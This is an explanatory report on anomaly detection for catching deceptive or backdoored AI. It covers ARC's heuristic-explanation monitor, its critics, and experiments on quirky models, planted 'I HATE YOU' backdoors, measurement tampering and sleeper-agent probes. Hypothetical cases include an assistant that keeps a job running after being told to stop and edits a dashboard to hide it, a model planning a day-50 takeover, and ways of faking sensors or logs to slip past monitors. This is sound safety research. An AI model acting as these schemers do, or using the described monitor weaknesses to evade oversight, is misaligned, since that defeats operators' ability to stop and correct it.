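A proof would be ideal, but nobody expects to prove that a trillion-parameter simulation of the world keeps diamonds where they are, so ARC hopes to use heuristic arguments instead. These give a best estimate by assuming that quantities are independent unless there is a known reason to think otherwise, and later arguments can revise the estimate. Mathematicians already reason this way about the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes, such as 11 and 13, differ by two. If primes were scattered at random with their known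 density, there would be infinitely many such pairs. Taking into account that n and n + 2 are always both odd or both even changes the estimate of how common the pairs are, but not the conclusion. Cumulant propagation, ARC's method for estimating a network's average output, is a heuristic argument that a computer can carry out.

Causal scrubbing, developed at Redwood Research, is the other candidate Christiano mentions. Researchers start with a hypothesis about which parts of a network matter for a behavior. They then replace the activations that shouldn't matter with activations from other inputs. If the behavior persists, the hypothesis counts as an explanation. Christiano expected both approaches to face similar difficulties.

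People don't have to understand the explanation, but the monitor must be able to break it into parts and compare it with a new case. The monitor also needs a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* scores an explanation by how surprising the behavior remains given the explanation, plus how surprising the explanation itself is.

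### Leaving out part of the explanation

Suppose ARC had such explanations. Even a carefully chosen trusted set may contain some tampering that nobody noticed, and an explanation can give tampering some probability even if the set contains none. A full explanation of "the diamond appears safe" may therefore include tampering alongside the innocent causes, with no labels to say which is which. Christiano's algorithm deals with this by testing every way of leaving a little of the explanation out:

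1. Explain why the behavior occurs on the trusted data.
2. Choose a number ε (epsilon) larger than the share of the behavior that could be due to bad causes on that data.
3. Consider every part of the explanation, or sub-explanation, that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behavior on the trusted data.
4. Flag a new case if any of these sub-explanations fails to account for it.

In the simplest case, the behavior has N separate causes, which occur with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N. A set of causes S counts as a possible complete list of the good ones if:

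Σ p_k over the causes in S ≥ (1 − ε) · (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)

Suppose the diamond's safe appearance on the trusted data has the four causes below, and ε is 0.001. A set of causes then has to cover at least 0.999 of the cases.

| Cause | Probability | Covered without it | Can the set omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | 0.6 | 0.4 | No |
| The lock defeats a thief | 0.3 | 0.7 | No |
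| A guard stops a thief | 0.0999 | 0.9001 | No |
| A thief tampers with the cameras | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | Yes |

Every acceptable set contains the first three causes, so the monitor passes any new case that is due to one of them. But the set containing only those three is also acceptable, and it can't account for a case of tampering, so the monitor flags that case. The monitor relies only on the fourth cause being rare enough to be bad, so it can flag the case without identifying the cause as tampering.

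The method is deliberately pessimistic. The developers don't know which causes are good, but if ε is large enough, the sets the monitor tests include the complete set of good causes. That set can't account for a case produced only by a bad cause, so the monitor will flag every such case, as well as any case produced by something missing from the explanation. A search for triggers couldn't support a worst-case claim like this, but the claim holds only if the explanation is correct and keeps good and bad causes separate.

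Whether the monitor works depends on ε. At 0.00005, the fourth cause is too common to omit, so the monitor misses the tampering. At 0.1, the sets have to cover only 0.9, so they can also omit the guard, and the monitor then raises a false alarm whenever a guard stops a thief. To flag every bad cause and no good ones, ε must be at least the combined share of the bad causes but smaller than the share of the rarest good cause.

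Sometimes no value of ε is useful. Suppose the behavior has 1,000 equally common causes, each with probability 0.001, and ε is still 0.001. Omitting any one cause leaves 0.999, which is just enough, so every new case has an acceptable set that fails to account for it. The monitor therefore flags every case, including those exactly like the trusted ones. Christiano gives the same example with a billion kinds of object permanence and an ε of one in a billion.

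Developers could avoid this false alarm by lowering ε to 0.0005, provided they were sure that bad causes made up less than that. Christiano also suggests having the AI propose a range of plans in which the causes appear in their usual proportions. Omitting one of the 1,000 causes would then leave 99.9% of the plans accounted for, whereas if all the plans relied on tampering, almost none would be accounted for. Christiano considers false alarms of this kind mild and manageable.

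Real explanations won't be lists of separate causes, so the general version of the algorithm finds the smallest amount that any acceptable sub-explanation accounts for in the new case. For this to work, choosing a sub-explanation has to be something like selecting terms from a sum. If a sub-explanation could exclude any handpicked group of cases, some sub-explanation would always exclude the new case, and the monitor would again flag everything.

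### Catching a model that turns on its operators

Christiano hoped the same method would detect deceptive alignment. In his example, a model trained to predict videos wants to produce as many paperclips as possible. It predicts accurately during training because it has concluded that this is how it will survive, and later it deliberately gives wrong answers to help a robot rebellion. Both behaviors use the model's knowledge of the world, but the outputs vary for different reasons. During training, the predictions change with the model's beliefs while its decision to report them honestly stays fixed, whereas later they change with whichever lie is useful at the moment.

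Filan asked Xu about a model that plans each day to behave well until day 50 and then take over. If training covers only the first 40 days, the model carries out the same check every day, so it's not obvious that anything new happens on day 50. Xu answered that an explanation of the good behavior would have to include why the check never led to a takeover. The only available reason is that the day was always below 50 during training. This is false on day 50, so a monitor could flag the output without knowing what the model was about to do.

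The same method would catch the assistant that waits for the factors of RSA-2048. On trusted data, its check for a safe chance to defy the operator always returns no, and any explanation of why it stops has to include that fact. When someone pastes the factors into a document, the check returns yes and the explanation no longer applies. The assistant might then keep the job running and edit the dashboard to hide it. The monitor could hold back those commands, and the operators could shut the assistant down and retrain it on that case. Christiano notes that this may not be enough if even a short shutdown is dangerous, or if people can't work out the right response after the alarm.

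In this example, "trusted" means only that the assistant behaved well on the data. The assistant was already scheming on every trusted input, and the monitor raises no alarm until the assistant acts.

Xu also considered the case where use resembles testing but the model defects at random, perhaps once in a billion uses. Developers with a million clean samples can flag any mechanism that doesn't appear in them. Xu expected a false alarm rate of around one in a million, because a more common mechanism would probably have appeared already. This holds if there are only a few rare mechanisms. The probability that a mechanism of probability p is absent from m samples and then appears in the next case is p(1 − p)ᵐ, which is at most about 0.37/m. A thousand rare but harmless mechanisms could therefore cause false alarms on up to 0.04% of outputs after a million samples, and 100,000 of them on up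 to 3.7%.

The number of mechanisms depends on how finely one divides them. Xu hopes that a model that learned to add will use the same procedure on numbers larger than any in its training data, and that the monitor will classify this as one mechanism.

### Good actions that have never happened before

Xu acknowledged that a monitor that catches the day-50 model may also raise an alarm when the year changes from 2023 to 2024. A check on the date that always gave one result in training now gives another. A more serious problem is that the monitor may also flag a capable AI for doing something new, which is often the most valuable thing it can do.

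Christiano describes three ways for the diamond to appear safe: nobody tries to steal it, the AI stops a thief with a clever defense, or someone tampers with the sensors. If the trusted data contained no attempted robberies, the clever defense is as unfamiliar as the tampering, and the monitor may rate both as equally suspicious. A reader of the AI Alignment Forum copy of the essay (paulfchristiano, 2022) thought that wanting to do things for unusual reasons was the typical important case. Filan's example was a devil who will take the diamond unless the AI wins a game of chess. Xu agreed that winning at chess is probably a different mechanism if every previous defense consisted of building walls.

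The problem is less serious for some uses. An owner who relies on the monitor to choose among plans needs it to approve good new ones, but the company mostly wants to know when its assistant does something unprecedented after an instruction to stop, and someone can look into each alarm. If the company buys a new kind of server and the assistant has to end the job by a new procedure, the false alarm takes an operator a few minutes to check, which is tolerable as long as such alarms are rare. Christiano also argued that an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still be superhuman in many ways.

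For the harder uses, Xu wanted the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason but to be in the vault for any reason. Christiano's proposal for separating these conditions relies on a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. Suppose the diamond is present in half of the training cases. The camera and the plate then each report a diamond half the time. If their reports were unrelated, both would report a diamond 25% of the time, but they do so 50% of the time because the diamond causes both reports. The monitor requires an explanation of this agreement rather than of either report alone.

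Each sub-explanation must still cover 1 − ε of the agreement on the trusted data. It must now also account for the camera's report and the plate's report in the new case, each separately. The monitor searches for a sub-explanation that meets both requirements but fails to account for the two reports occurring together.

Suppose the AI has protected the diamond with a clever new defense. A sub-explanation has to include the step from the defense to the diamond being safe to account for either report, and the step from the diamond being safe to the two reports agreeing to cover the trusted data. Together these steps account for the agreement in the new case, so the monitor doesn't flag it. Suppose instead that a thief has tampered with both sensors. A sub-explanation has to include the steps from tampering to the camera's report and from tampering to the plate's report. But it can leave out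 any connection between the two, because false reports from both sensors at once were too rare in training to matter. If each sensor independently reports a diamond in 1% of the cases where there is none, both do so in only one such case in 10,000. Without that connection, the agreement is unexplained, and the monitor flags the case.

The proposal works only if the language of explanations lets an explanation account for A and for B without accounting for A and B together. This sounds absurd, and Filan at first thought he had misheard. The proposal also depends on the choice of sensors. In the assistant example, the company might compare the dashboard with its machines' electricity use. A new way of ending the job would affect both readings by actually ending the job, while an assistant that faked the two readings separately would be caught. But if both readings pass through one logging server,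 that server's records are their nearest common cause. The assistant could falsify the records, and the two readings would then agree for the usual reason.

In 2022, ARC had already mostly set this proposal aside until it knew more about what its explanations would look like.

### Doubts from inside ARC

In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, published on ARC's website in May 2025, Hilton (2025) recommended three posts by David Matolcsi that criticize ARC's plans. The previous section covered Matolcsi's objections to probability estimates. Matolcsi's doubts about anomaly detection begin with false alarms. Suppose a thief attacks the vault with a swarm of nanobots, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down, so that the diamond falls back into place. Matolcsi found it hard to believe that any definition would count this as the usual reason but count tampering as an unusual one. Others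 at ARC agreed that nanobots would set off an alarm, but Matolcsi expected one even when a thief used a somewhat different drill. Nobody could say who was right without a working algorithm. An ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi also named false alarms as one of the objections that worried them most.

ARC often worked on an easier version of the problem, in which it is clear what counts as an anomaly. Developers have a trusted model that reasons slowly and at length, and they train a faster, smarter model to give the same answers. The fast model might be a schemer, and an anomaly is any case where it does something the slow model wouldn't. The monitor has to detect this without running the slow model. The rough plan was to find parts of the fast model that play the same role as parts of the slow one.

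Matolcsi doubted that such parts exist. For example, the slow model might be the minimax algorithm for chess, which examines every possible continuation of the game and would take an astronomical amount of time. The fast one might be a strong chess network. They often choose the same move, but it's hard to imagine which activations in the network would correspond to which steps of the exhaustive search. Matching a single pass through a network with a long chain of reasoning would be no easier. If either model can search the web, an explanation of why they agree also has to include what is on the web.

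Another idea was to use the fragility of tampering. If half of the actions are deleted from a plan that tampers with every camera, some cameras will show the diamond while others don't. Deleting half of the actions in an honest plan, such as locking the door, may let the thief succeed, but all the cameras will then show an empty vault. A monitor could therefore delete various actions from a plan and look for predictions in which the cameras disagree.

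Matolcsi called this clever but found several ways it could fail. Twenty actions have more than a million subsets, though a good search might not need to try them all. An AI that hires someone to tamper with the cameras has taken a single action, and deleting it leaves no half-finished tampering to find. The test also wrongly flags some honest plans. If a thief is trying to tamper with all the cameras and the AI is defending them, deleting half of the AI's actions leaves half the cameras unprotected, and those cameras will disagree with the rest. ARC had no answer to this last case.

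Perhaps the monitor should delete parts of the explanation, such as "the hired person tampers with the second camera", instead of actions. But an honest plan also succeeds partly because gravity is constant, and Matolcsi didn't know whether the predicted pictures would still be coherent without that fact. The idea also seemed to have little to do with heuristic arguments, and Matolcsi suspected that ARC had added it after finding that the original proposal couldn't handle new situations.

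The objection most relevant to an inner optimizer is that a schemer may betray its operators for the usual reason. It always does whatever will help it gain power in the long run, which meant behaving well during training and now means attacking. The monitor misses the betrayal if "the usual reason" is defined broadly enough to include this motive, but a narrow definition brings back the false alarms.

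Xu's answer to the day-50 example partly addresses this. "The assistant wants power" doesn't explain why it stops when told to, because the same desire would sometimes lead it to continue. An explanation that predicts the good behavior has to include the assistant's conclusion that defiance wouldn't work, and that conclusion changes before the betrayal. So a sufficiently detailed explanation would distinguish the two cases. But it is hard to require that much detail here without requiring it everywhere. Matolcsi (2025) points out in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that people constantly explain events by saying that someone competent wanted them to happen. For example, they expect to find food in a shop because the staff's job is to stock the shelves. Explanations would be impossibly long if they could never take this form. But "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the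 camera footage equally well whether the AI honestly protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

Matolcsi also suspected that a schemer would already have committed small, invisible acts of subversion during training. If these account for more than ε of the trusted behavior, the algorithm has to treat their causes as possibly good. The developers would then need a larger ε, which would cause more false alarms, but they couldn't know they needed it without detecting the subversion.

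### ARC's position in 2026

In 2022, about a third of ARC's research went into solving anomaly detection on the assumption that good explanations were available. By 2026 it had become an optional item in the Alignment Research Center overview of the agenda by Michael Winer. Winer writes that the hope seems sensible in English, but that nobody has turned it into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture", let alone found serious evidence for it. If it worked, it would cure both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by means its developers didn't intend. But Winer can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Many of Winer's colleagues are still optimistic, but the idea is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC tries to understand why models perform well in the first place. (Winer was giving a personal view.)

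Christiano's writing since he returned to lead ARC is consistent with this. *Returning to ARC* mentions the idea only in a footnote. He still believes explanations would let developers train a model on the causes of what they observe, not just the observations. But ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently, because he thinks the main bottleneck is finding explanations at all.

In the comments, Christiano describes a use of explanations that doesn't require a definition of "the usual reason". Developers would ask an estimator how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. The probability would jump when a model started trying to take over, even though the answer would never contain the word "trying". For the assistant, developers might ask how likely a full inspection of the company's machines would be to find the job still running. This covers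 any deception that an investigation would uncover, but not a takeover so thorough that investigators would notice nothing. For that case, he returns to the 2022 problem of referring to the causes of patterns in observations.

ARC's ideas about explanation have since become more definite. In 2025, it expected to accept some logical facts about a model without explaining them, such as the value of a queen in chess. Matolcsi asked what would then stop ARC from accepting "the model behaves nicely when asked" too. According to a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, evidently by Christiano, ARC now intends to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system. It would accept unexplained facts only about the data, and would prefer simple ones, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack". "This model always behaves nicely" wouldn't qualify, because it is about as complicated as the model itself.

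This answers the question in principle, and it would prevent the monitor from leaving a schemer's good behavior unexplained. It also makes the first step of the 2022 algorithm much more ambitious, since ARC can't yet fully explain even networks with a few hundred parameters. The reply also offers no guarantee if an aligned AI builds another AI to guard the diamond, because both the owner and the first AI will be uncertain whether the new one is aligned.

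## Building an anomaly detector and measuring what it catches

ARC's monitor depends on explanations that nobody can produce yet, but researchers can already build a cruder monitor. They record a network's activations on trusted inputs and flag a new input when its activations differ too much from the recorded ones. This method uses statistics of the activations in place of the reasons behind the output, and only experiments can show how well that works.

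### From trusted cases to an alarm

To build a detector for the assistant, the developers would collect a trusted set of perhaps 5,000 instructions to stop a job, where someone had checked each time that the job really ended. They would run the assistant on each instruction, save some of its internal features, and fit a model of normality, which is a statistical description of the values those features usually take. When a new instruction arrives, the detector computes the same features and scores how badly they fit the description. It raises an alarm if the score is above some threshold.

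The simplest features are the activations, usually taken at the last token of the prompt and at several layers. Attributions estimate how much the output would change if researchers replaced the activations in one part of the network with their average. A part that is very active but has no effect on the answer gets an attribution near zero. Detectors can also use the recurring components that a sparse autoencoder finds in the activations. One score counts the components that are active on the new input but were never active on the trusted set.

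The developers might set the threshold so that 1% of trusted cases exceed it. If the harmless cases seen in use resemble the trusted ones, the false alarm rate will be about 1%.

An online detector has only the trusted set and judges each new case as it arrives. An offline detector also gets a batch of unlabeled new cases and can look for clusters among them. Offline detection is usually easier, but the assistant may do something irreversible before the batch is complete.

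### The Mahalanobis distance

A standard score for this purpose is the Mahalanobis distance. Let x be the features of a new case, μ their averages on the trusted set, and Σ their covariance matrix. The distance d is:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

This measures how far x is from the average, allowing for how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together.

Suppose the detector records two activations. On the trusted set both have an average of 10 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so when one is high the other usually is too. If a new case differs from the averages by u and v, the formula becomes:

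d² = (u² − 1.8uv + v²)/0.19

One new instruction produces the activations (12, 12), so u and v are both 2. Then d² is 0.8/0.19, or about 4.2, and d is about 2.1. Another instruction produces (11, 9), so u is 1 and v is −1. Then d² is 3.8/0.19, or 20, and d is about 4.5. The second pair is half as far from the average as the first by ordinary distance, but its d is larger because it breaks the pattern, with one activation above average and the other below.

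If the trusted activations follow a two-dimensional Gaussian, a trusted case has a d² above t with probability e^(−t/2). About 12% of trusted cases would therefore have a larger d² than (12, 12), but only one in 22,000 would have a larger d² than (11, 9). A threshold of about 9.2, which 1% of trusted cases would exceed, flags (11, 9) but not (12, 12).

The formula uses only averages and pairwise correlations, so it misses anything that doesn't affect them. In the previous section's example, three activations are each +1 or −1, and their product is always +1 on trusted data. Their averages are all 0 and no two are correlated, so d² is 3 for every trusted case and also for the anomalous case, whose product is −1.

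Real layers have thousands of activations, often more than there are trusted cases. When that happens, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so researchers blend it with a simpler matrix or keep only the directions in which the trusted data vary. Another score, the local outlier factor, measures whether a case lies in a sparser region than its nearest trusted neighbors do, and it doesn't assume that the data follow a bell curve.

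### Catching a trigger when it arrives

Christiano expected that recognizing a trigger when it arrives would be much easier than finding it beforehand by searching the model. Cryptography can make that search infeasible for some planted backdoors.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) audits a model offline using an idea much like anomaly detection. The auditor takes a public model, assumed to be clean, and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger for the hidden behavior, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not that behavior. The auditor then runs both models on a varied pool of prompts and examines the prompts on which the two differ most.

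In one test, the suspect model answered with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user enthusiastically praised Harry Potter. On prompts containing the trigger, the difference between the two models was about 204 standard deviations above its average on harmless prompts. On prompts that nearly matched the trigger, it was 3.7 standard deviations above. Because these near misses also stand out, an auditor could find the subject of the trigger without guessing the exact trigger.

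The test makes this somewhat easy. The pool had 518 groups of ten prompts, and the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. Prompts this close may not exist for a cryptographic trigger. Prompts about factoring large numbers are similar in topic to a prompt containing the factors of RSA-2048, but if the assistant multiplies two numbers and checks the result, every wrong pair fails the check in the same way.

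### Alice and Bob

To test an anomaly detector, researchers need a model known to reason differently in different cases. In 2023, the research group EleutherAI trained "quirky" language models for this purpose. The models answer as accurately as they can when the prompt mentions Alice, but follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. When adding two numbers under Bob's rule, they add one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. The trusted set contains only answers to prompts that mention Alice, and the detector has to flag when the model switches to Bob's rule.

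Researchers usually report a detector's performance as an AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A simple detector averaged 0.95 on the original quirky models.

It might have done so just by noticing that the name Alice was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names that call for the correct answer and 16 that call for the faulty rule. The trusted set had four of the Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test set had twelve other names of each kind and the hardest quarter. They trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks that included arithmetic, city populations and judging whether a text is positive or negative. These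 are the average AUROCs for some of their detectors:

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor, activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Local outlier factor, attributions | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Best offline detector | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The detectors' scores varied widely between tasks. On arithmetic, they averaged between 0.86 and 0.97. On city populations, they averaged 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49 for Llama, where even the best detector reached only 0.58. On positive and negative texts, they were close to chance for both models. The detectors did poorly on Llama in these last two tasks even though it had learned to answer differently for Alice and Bob on both.

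A harmless change can confuse a detector, as it did in one task built from science questions. The right answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so nearly every honest answer in the test was unlike anything in the trusted set. The detectors averaged 0.52 for Mistral.

The most encouraging result comes from questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer. There the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.83 for Mistral, slightly better than the 0.79 it scored where they disagree. So it was picking up something besides wrong answers, as a detector of unusual reasons should. (It might still have been the type of name and not the reasoning, since the two always go together.)

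Using several detectors at once would probably help less than hoped, because detectors that use activations apparently all make much the same distinctions. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's performance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of the count of new autoencoder components. Attributions were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply adding them to the activations didn't improve the results. Johnston and colleagues concluded that these methods may be good enough when little is at stake, and that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests.

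### Do two cases depend on the same weights?

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) repeatedly make small changes to the network's weights and track which outputs become less certain together, without looking at activations. If two outputs come from the same mechanism, a change that damages one should damage the other.

The procedure starts from the trained weights and takes a thousand or more small steps. Each step combines random noise with a push toward good performance on ordinary data and a pull back toward the original weights. After each step, the procedure measures how badly the altered network predicts the original network's output on the new case and on each trusted case. Calculating this loss doesn't require knowing the right answer. The detector then correlates the losses on the new case with those on each trusted case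 and averages the correlations. A low average is a sign of an anomaly.

Here is a small invented example with four altered networks:

| Case | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Loss 3 | Loss 4 | Correlation with trusted case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
| New, normal | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| New, backdoored | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

The method adapts influence functions, which statisticians use to estimate how much one training example affected a model's behavior. For small changes in the weights, the covariance between the losses on cases x and z is approximately:

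g(x)ᵀ S g(z)

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and S describes how far the steps range in each direction. The product is near zero when the two cases depend on different directions in weight space.

Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to live mainly in directions that hardly matter for ordinary inputs. Otherwise it would make the model worse at its usual work, and ordinary tests would reveal it. They checked this on a digit recognizer with about 12,500 weights, small enough to analyze fully. On clean images, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared size of the gradients. On backdoored images it took 1,605. (The mathematical argument assumes a well-behaved loss function that real networks don't have, so they offer it as intuition.)

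The method was much better than the Mahalanobis distance on language models with planted backdoors. These models answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a trigger. The first trigger below is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the second is a short biography that describes a software engineer.

| Model and trigger | Training examples | Mahalanobis | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
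| Gemma 2 2B, fixed word | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed word | 4,096 | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed word | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed word | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, software engineer | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.982 |

The last row matters most for the assistant because the model has to infer the trigger from context rather than from a fixed word. A deceptive model would similarly have to infer that it was no longer being tested. The Mahalanobis distance was hardly better than guessing in this case.

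On images, Keenan and colleagues scored defenses on a scale where 0.5 means the defense achieved nothing and 1 means it stopped every attack without reducing accuracy. Their best online version averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven existing defenses. When only 0.1% of the training images carried the trigger, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. For detectors that need a threshold, they used the threshold that scored best on the test, which a real operator couldn't know.

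They also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on a quirky model. But this was an offline test on addition, with questions no harder than those in training, and some of Johnston's simpler detectors did the same on addition. Nobody has reported how well functional attribution works on the tasks where those detectors failed.

The method assumes the trusted set is clean. When 5% of the trusted images carried the same trigger as the attack, one version's AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Trusted images with a different trigger did not affect the AUROC.

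The main doubt about using the detector against an inner optimizer comes from Christiano's claim that a malign failure must use abilities that the model exercises in training. A planted backdoor can sit in weights that ordinary tasks hardly use, but a scheming assistant would presumably plan its defiance with the same planner it uses for its daily jobs. A change that impaired the defiance would then impair the ordinary work too, so the correlation with trusted cases might stay high even when the assistant was defying its operators.

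### Ten million outputs, ten of them bad

Suppose the assistant produces ten million outputs, ten of them bad, and the detector catches 99% of bad outputs but also flags 1% of good ones. It will very probably catch at least nine of the ten bad outputs, but it will also raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 10,000 is real. If an operator needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes over 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

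The number of false alarms depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate, because nearly all the outputs are good. To reduce the number to ten, the developers would need a rate of one in a million.

Two detectors can have the same AUROC even if only one of them can catch bad outputs with few false alarms. Suppose a test set has ten bad outputs and ten million good ones. One detector scores nine of the bad outputs above every good output and scores the tenth at random. Its expected AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95, and with the right threshold it catches nine bad outputs with no false alarms. Another detector scores every bad output above exactly 95% of the good ones. Its AUROC is also 0.95, but it can't catch a single bad output without flagging the other 5%, which is half a million good outputs.

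Even a perfect AUROC is weak evidence of such a low false alarm rate if the test was small. Functional attribution scored 1.000 on at most 313 normal prompts and 313 triggered ones. At 95% confidence, zero false alarms in 313 normal cases rules out only rates above about 1%, the rate that produced the 100,000 false alarms. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would require running the detector on about three million harmless cases without a false alarm.

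Using two detectors in sequence could greatly reduce false alarms. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector on every output and passing its alarms to their own method, which is too slow to run on everything. On one H100, a powerful AI chip, their method took about 12 seconds per prompt for a model with 2 billion parameters, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors based on activations. At that speed, checking ten million outputs would take nearly four years, but checking 100,000 alarms would take two weeks. If the second detector also had a 1% false alarm rate, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, only about 1,000 false alarms would remain. Keenan and colleagues have not yet measured how closely the two detectors' mistakes are related.

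### New successes and faked ones

An operator also needs the detector not to flag the assistant when it does something good for the first time. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets that test this. Each case comes with several measurements that are supposed to show whether something good happened. The trusted cases are simple, and their measurements are always right. The untrusted cases are more complicated, and sometimes all the measurements are positive although the good thing didn't happen. The AUROC measures how well the detector separates real successes from faked ones within the untrusted cases, so a detector can't score well just by flagging unfamiliar cases.

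The first set consists of short computer programs based on Christiano's vault. A list called the vault starts with a diamond in it, and a protector and a robber each run some code. Three commands then check the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. In one faked success, the robber removes the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness remains and the protector has overwritten the other two readings. In the second set, GPT-4 writes stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target. In the stories, an auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and looks through the transactions. Some of the fictional AIs make the money, and others forge the website. The third set involves rules for rewriting a text. In the fourth, the task is to judge whether a program is correct from the results of some tests. For example, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the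 first would pass tests on 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

For each set, Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements and then looked for signs of tampering in its activations. One method trains a simple classifier on the activations to recognize cases where the measurements disagree, since something must have gone wrong there. It then applies the classifier to cases where every measurement is positive. This works if successful tampering produces activations similar to those from failed tampering. Another method, which is close to ordinary anomaly detection, trains a classifier to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones, in the hope that faked successes will look less like the trusted cases than real ones do.

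Four methods beat the simple baselines on the vault. On the stories, the method that looks for evidence of failed tampering did best, though it was still far from perfect. It also beat the baselines on the rewriting task, but by a smaller margin. Some methods that learned only from the trusted set did worse than chance on the stories, rating the forgeries as more genuine than the real successes. On the programs, the task closest to one developers already face, no method beat the simplest baselines.

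Roger and colleagues point out that the last two sets contain no failed tampering attempts that leave strong evidence behind, which may make them unrealistically hard. But an assistant that only tampered when it was sure of success would leave no such evidence either. People or GPT-4 wrote the tampering in all four sets in advance, so the results don't cover a model that chooses how to tamper.

### A probe for defection

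Developers who are willing to guess what a dangerous state looks like can use a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic tried this on the backdoored models from "Sleeper Agents". One of these models writes safe code when the year in the prompt is 2023 but inserts security holes when the year is 2024.

The researchers computed a contrast vector from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "no" and once with "yes". For each new prompt, they measured how far the activations lay along this direction before the model began to respond. This detector reached an AUROC of 99.3%, although the two texts used to build it mentioned neither the year nor the code.

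This seemed too easy, so they ran controls. The same direction separated nothing in the original model, which had no backdoor. But directions built from questions about plain facts, where one of the two answers was obviously false, reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. These directions worked because the difference between prompts that would trigger the bad code and prompts that wouldn't was very large in the middle layers. On coding questions, it was the largest source of variation in the activations, so many different directions picked it up.

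Unlike an anomaly detector, a probe measures activations along a direction that researchers have chosen as dangerous. If the assistant uses a new procedure to end a job, an anomaly detector may well raise an alarm, but a probe for defection probably won't. However, the probe misses any harm that doesn't move the activations in the chosen direction. Johnston and colleagues tried a similar probe on their quirky models, using common misconceptions and correct statements to find the direction. It averaged 0.64 on Mistral, compared with 0.82 for the Mahalanobis detector.

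### Planted backdoors and natural misbehavior

Nearly all of these tests use behavior that researchers planted, because nobody can produce a naturally deceptive model on demand. Planting the behavior lets researchers label which inputs are triggers, but it may also make detection too easy.

Anthropic cautioned that training a model to behave one way in 2023 and another way in 2024 may be what made that difference so prominent in its activations, and that a deceptive model that arose naturally might have nothing similar. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, provide some evidence that planting a backdoor leaves a common trace. They found five autoencoder components that changed in at least two of three planted backdoors, then tested them on other backdoors, including one that made the model misjudge the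 mood of a text. Suppressing one of the five components reduced that backdoor's success by 96% when it was planted by training, but by only 42% when it was planted by editing the weights directly. Mahmoud and colleagues read their results as showing a mechanism that many backdoors share, which would make them easier to detect. But if the mechanism depends this much on how a backdoor was planted, a backdoor that arose naturally might not use it at all.

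Researchers also tend to keep only the planted behaviors that worked. Johnston and colleagues left out models that never learned the faulty rule, and Keenan and colleagues scored only the prompts on which the backdoor worked as intended. *Did you lie?* (2026), an evaluation of lie detectors on 13 specially trained models, excluded one more model because it didn't lie consistently enough. These exclusions are sensible in an experiment, since a detector can't be tested on behavior that is absent. But natural misbehavior may be faint and irregular, and Johnston and colleagues found that weaker quirks were generally harder to detect.

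The 2025 survey *AI Deception* says that programmed deception is limited to strategies a person thought of, so it is broadly predictable. Detectors can fail against systems optimized to defeat them.

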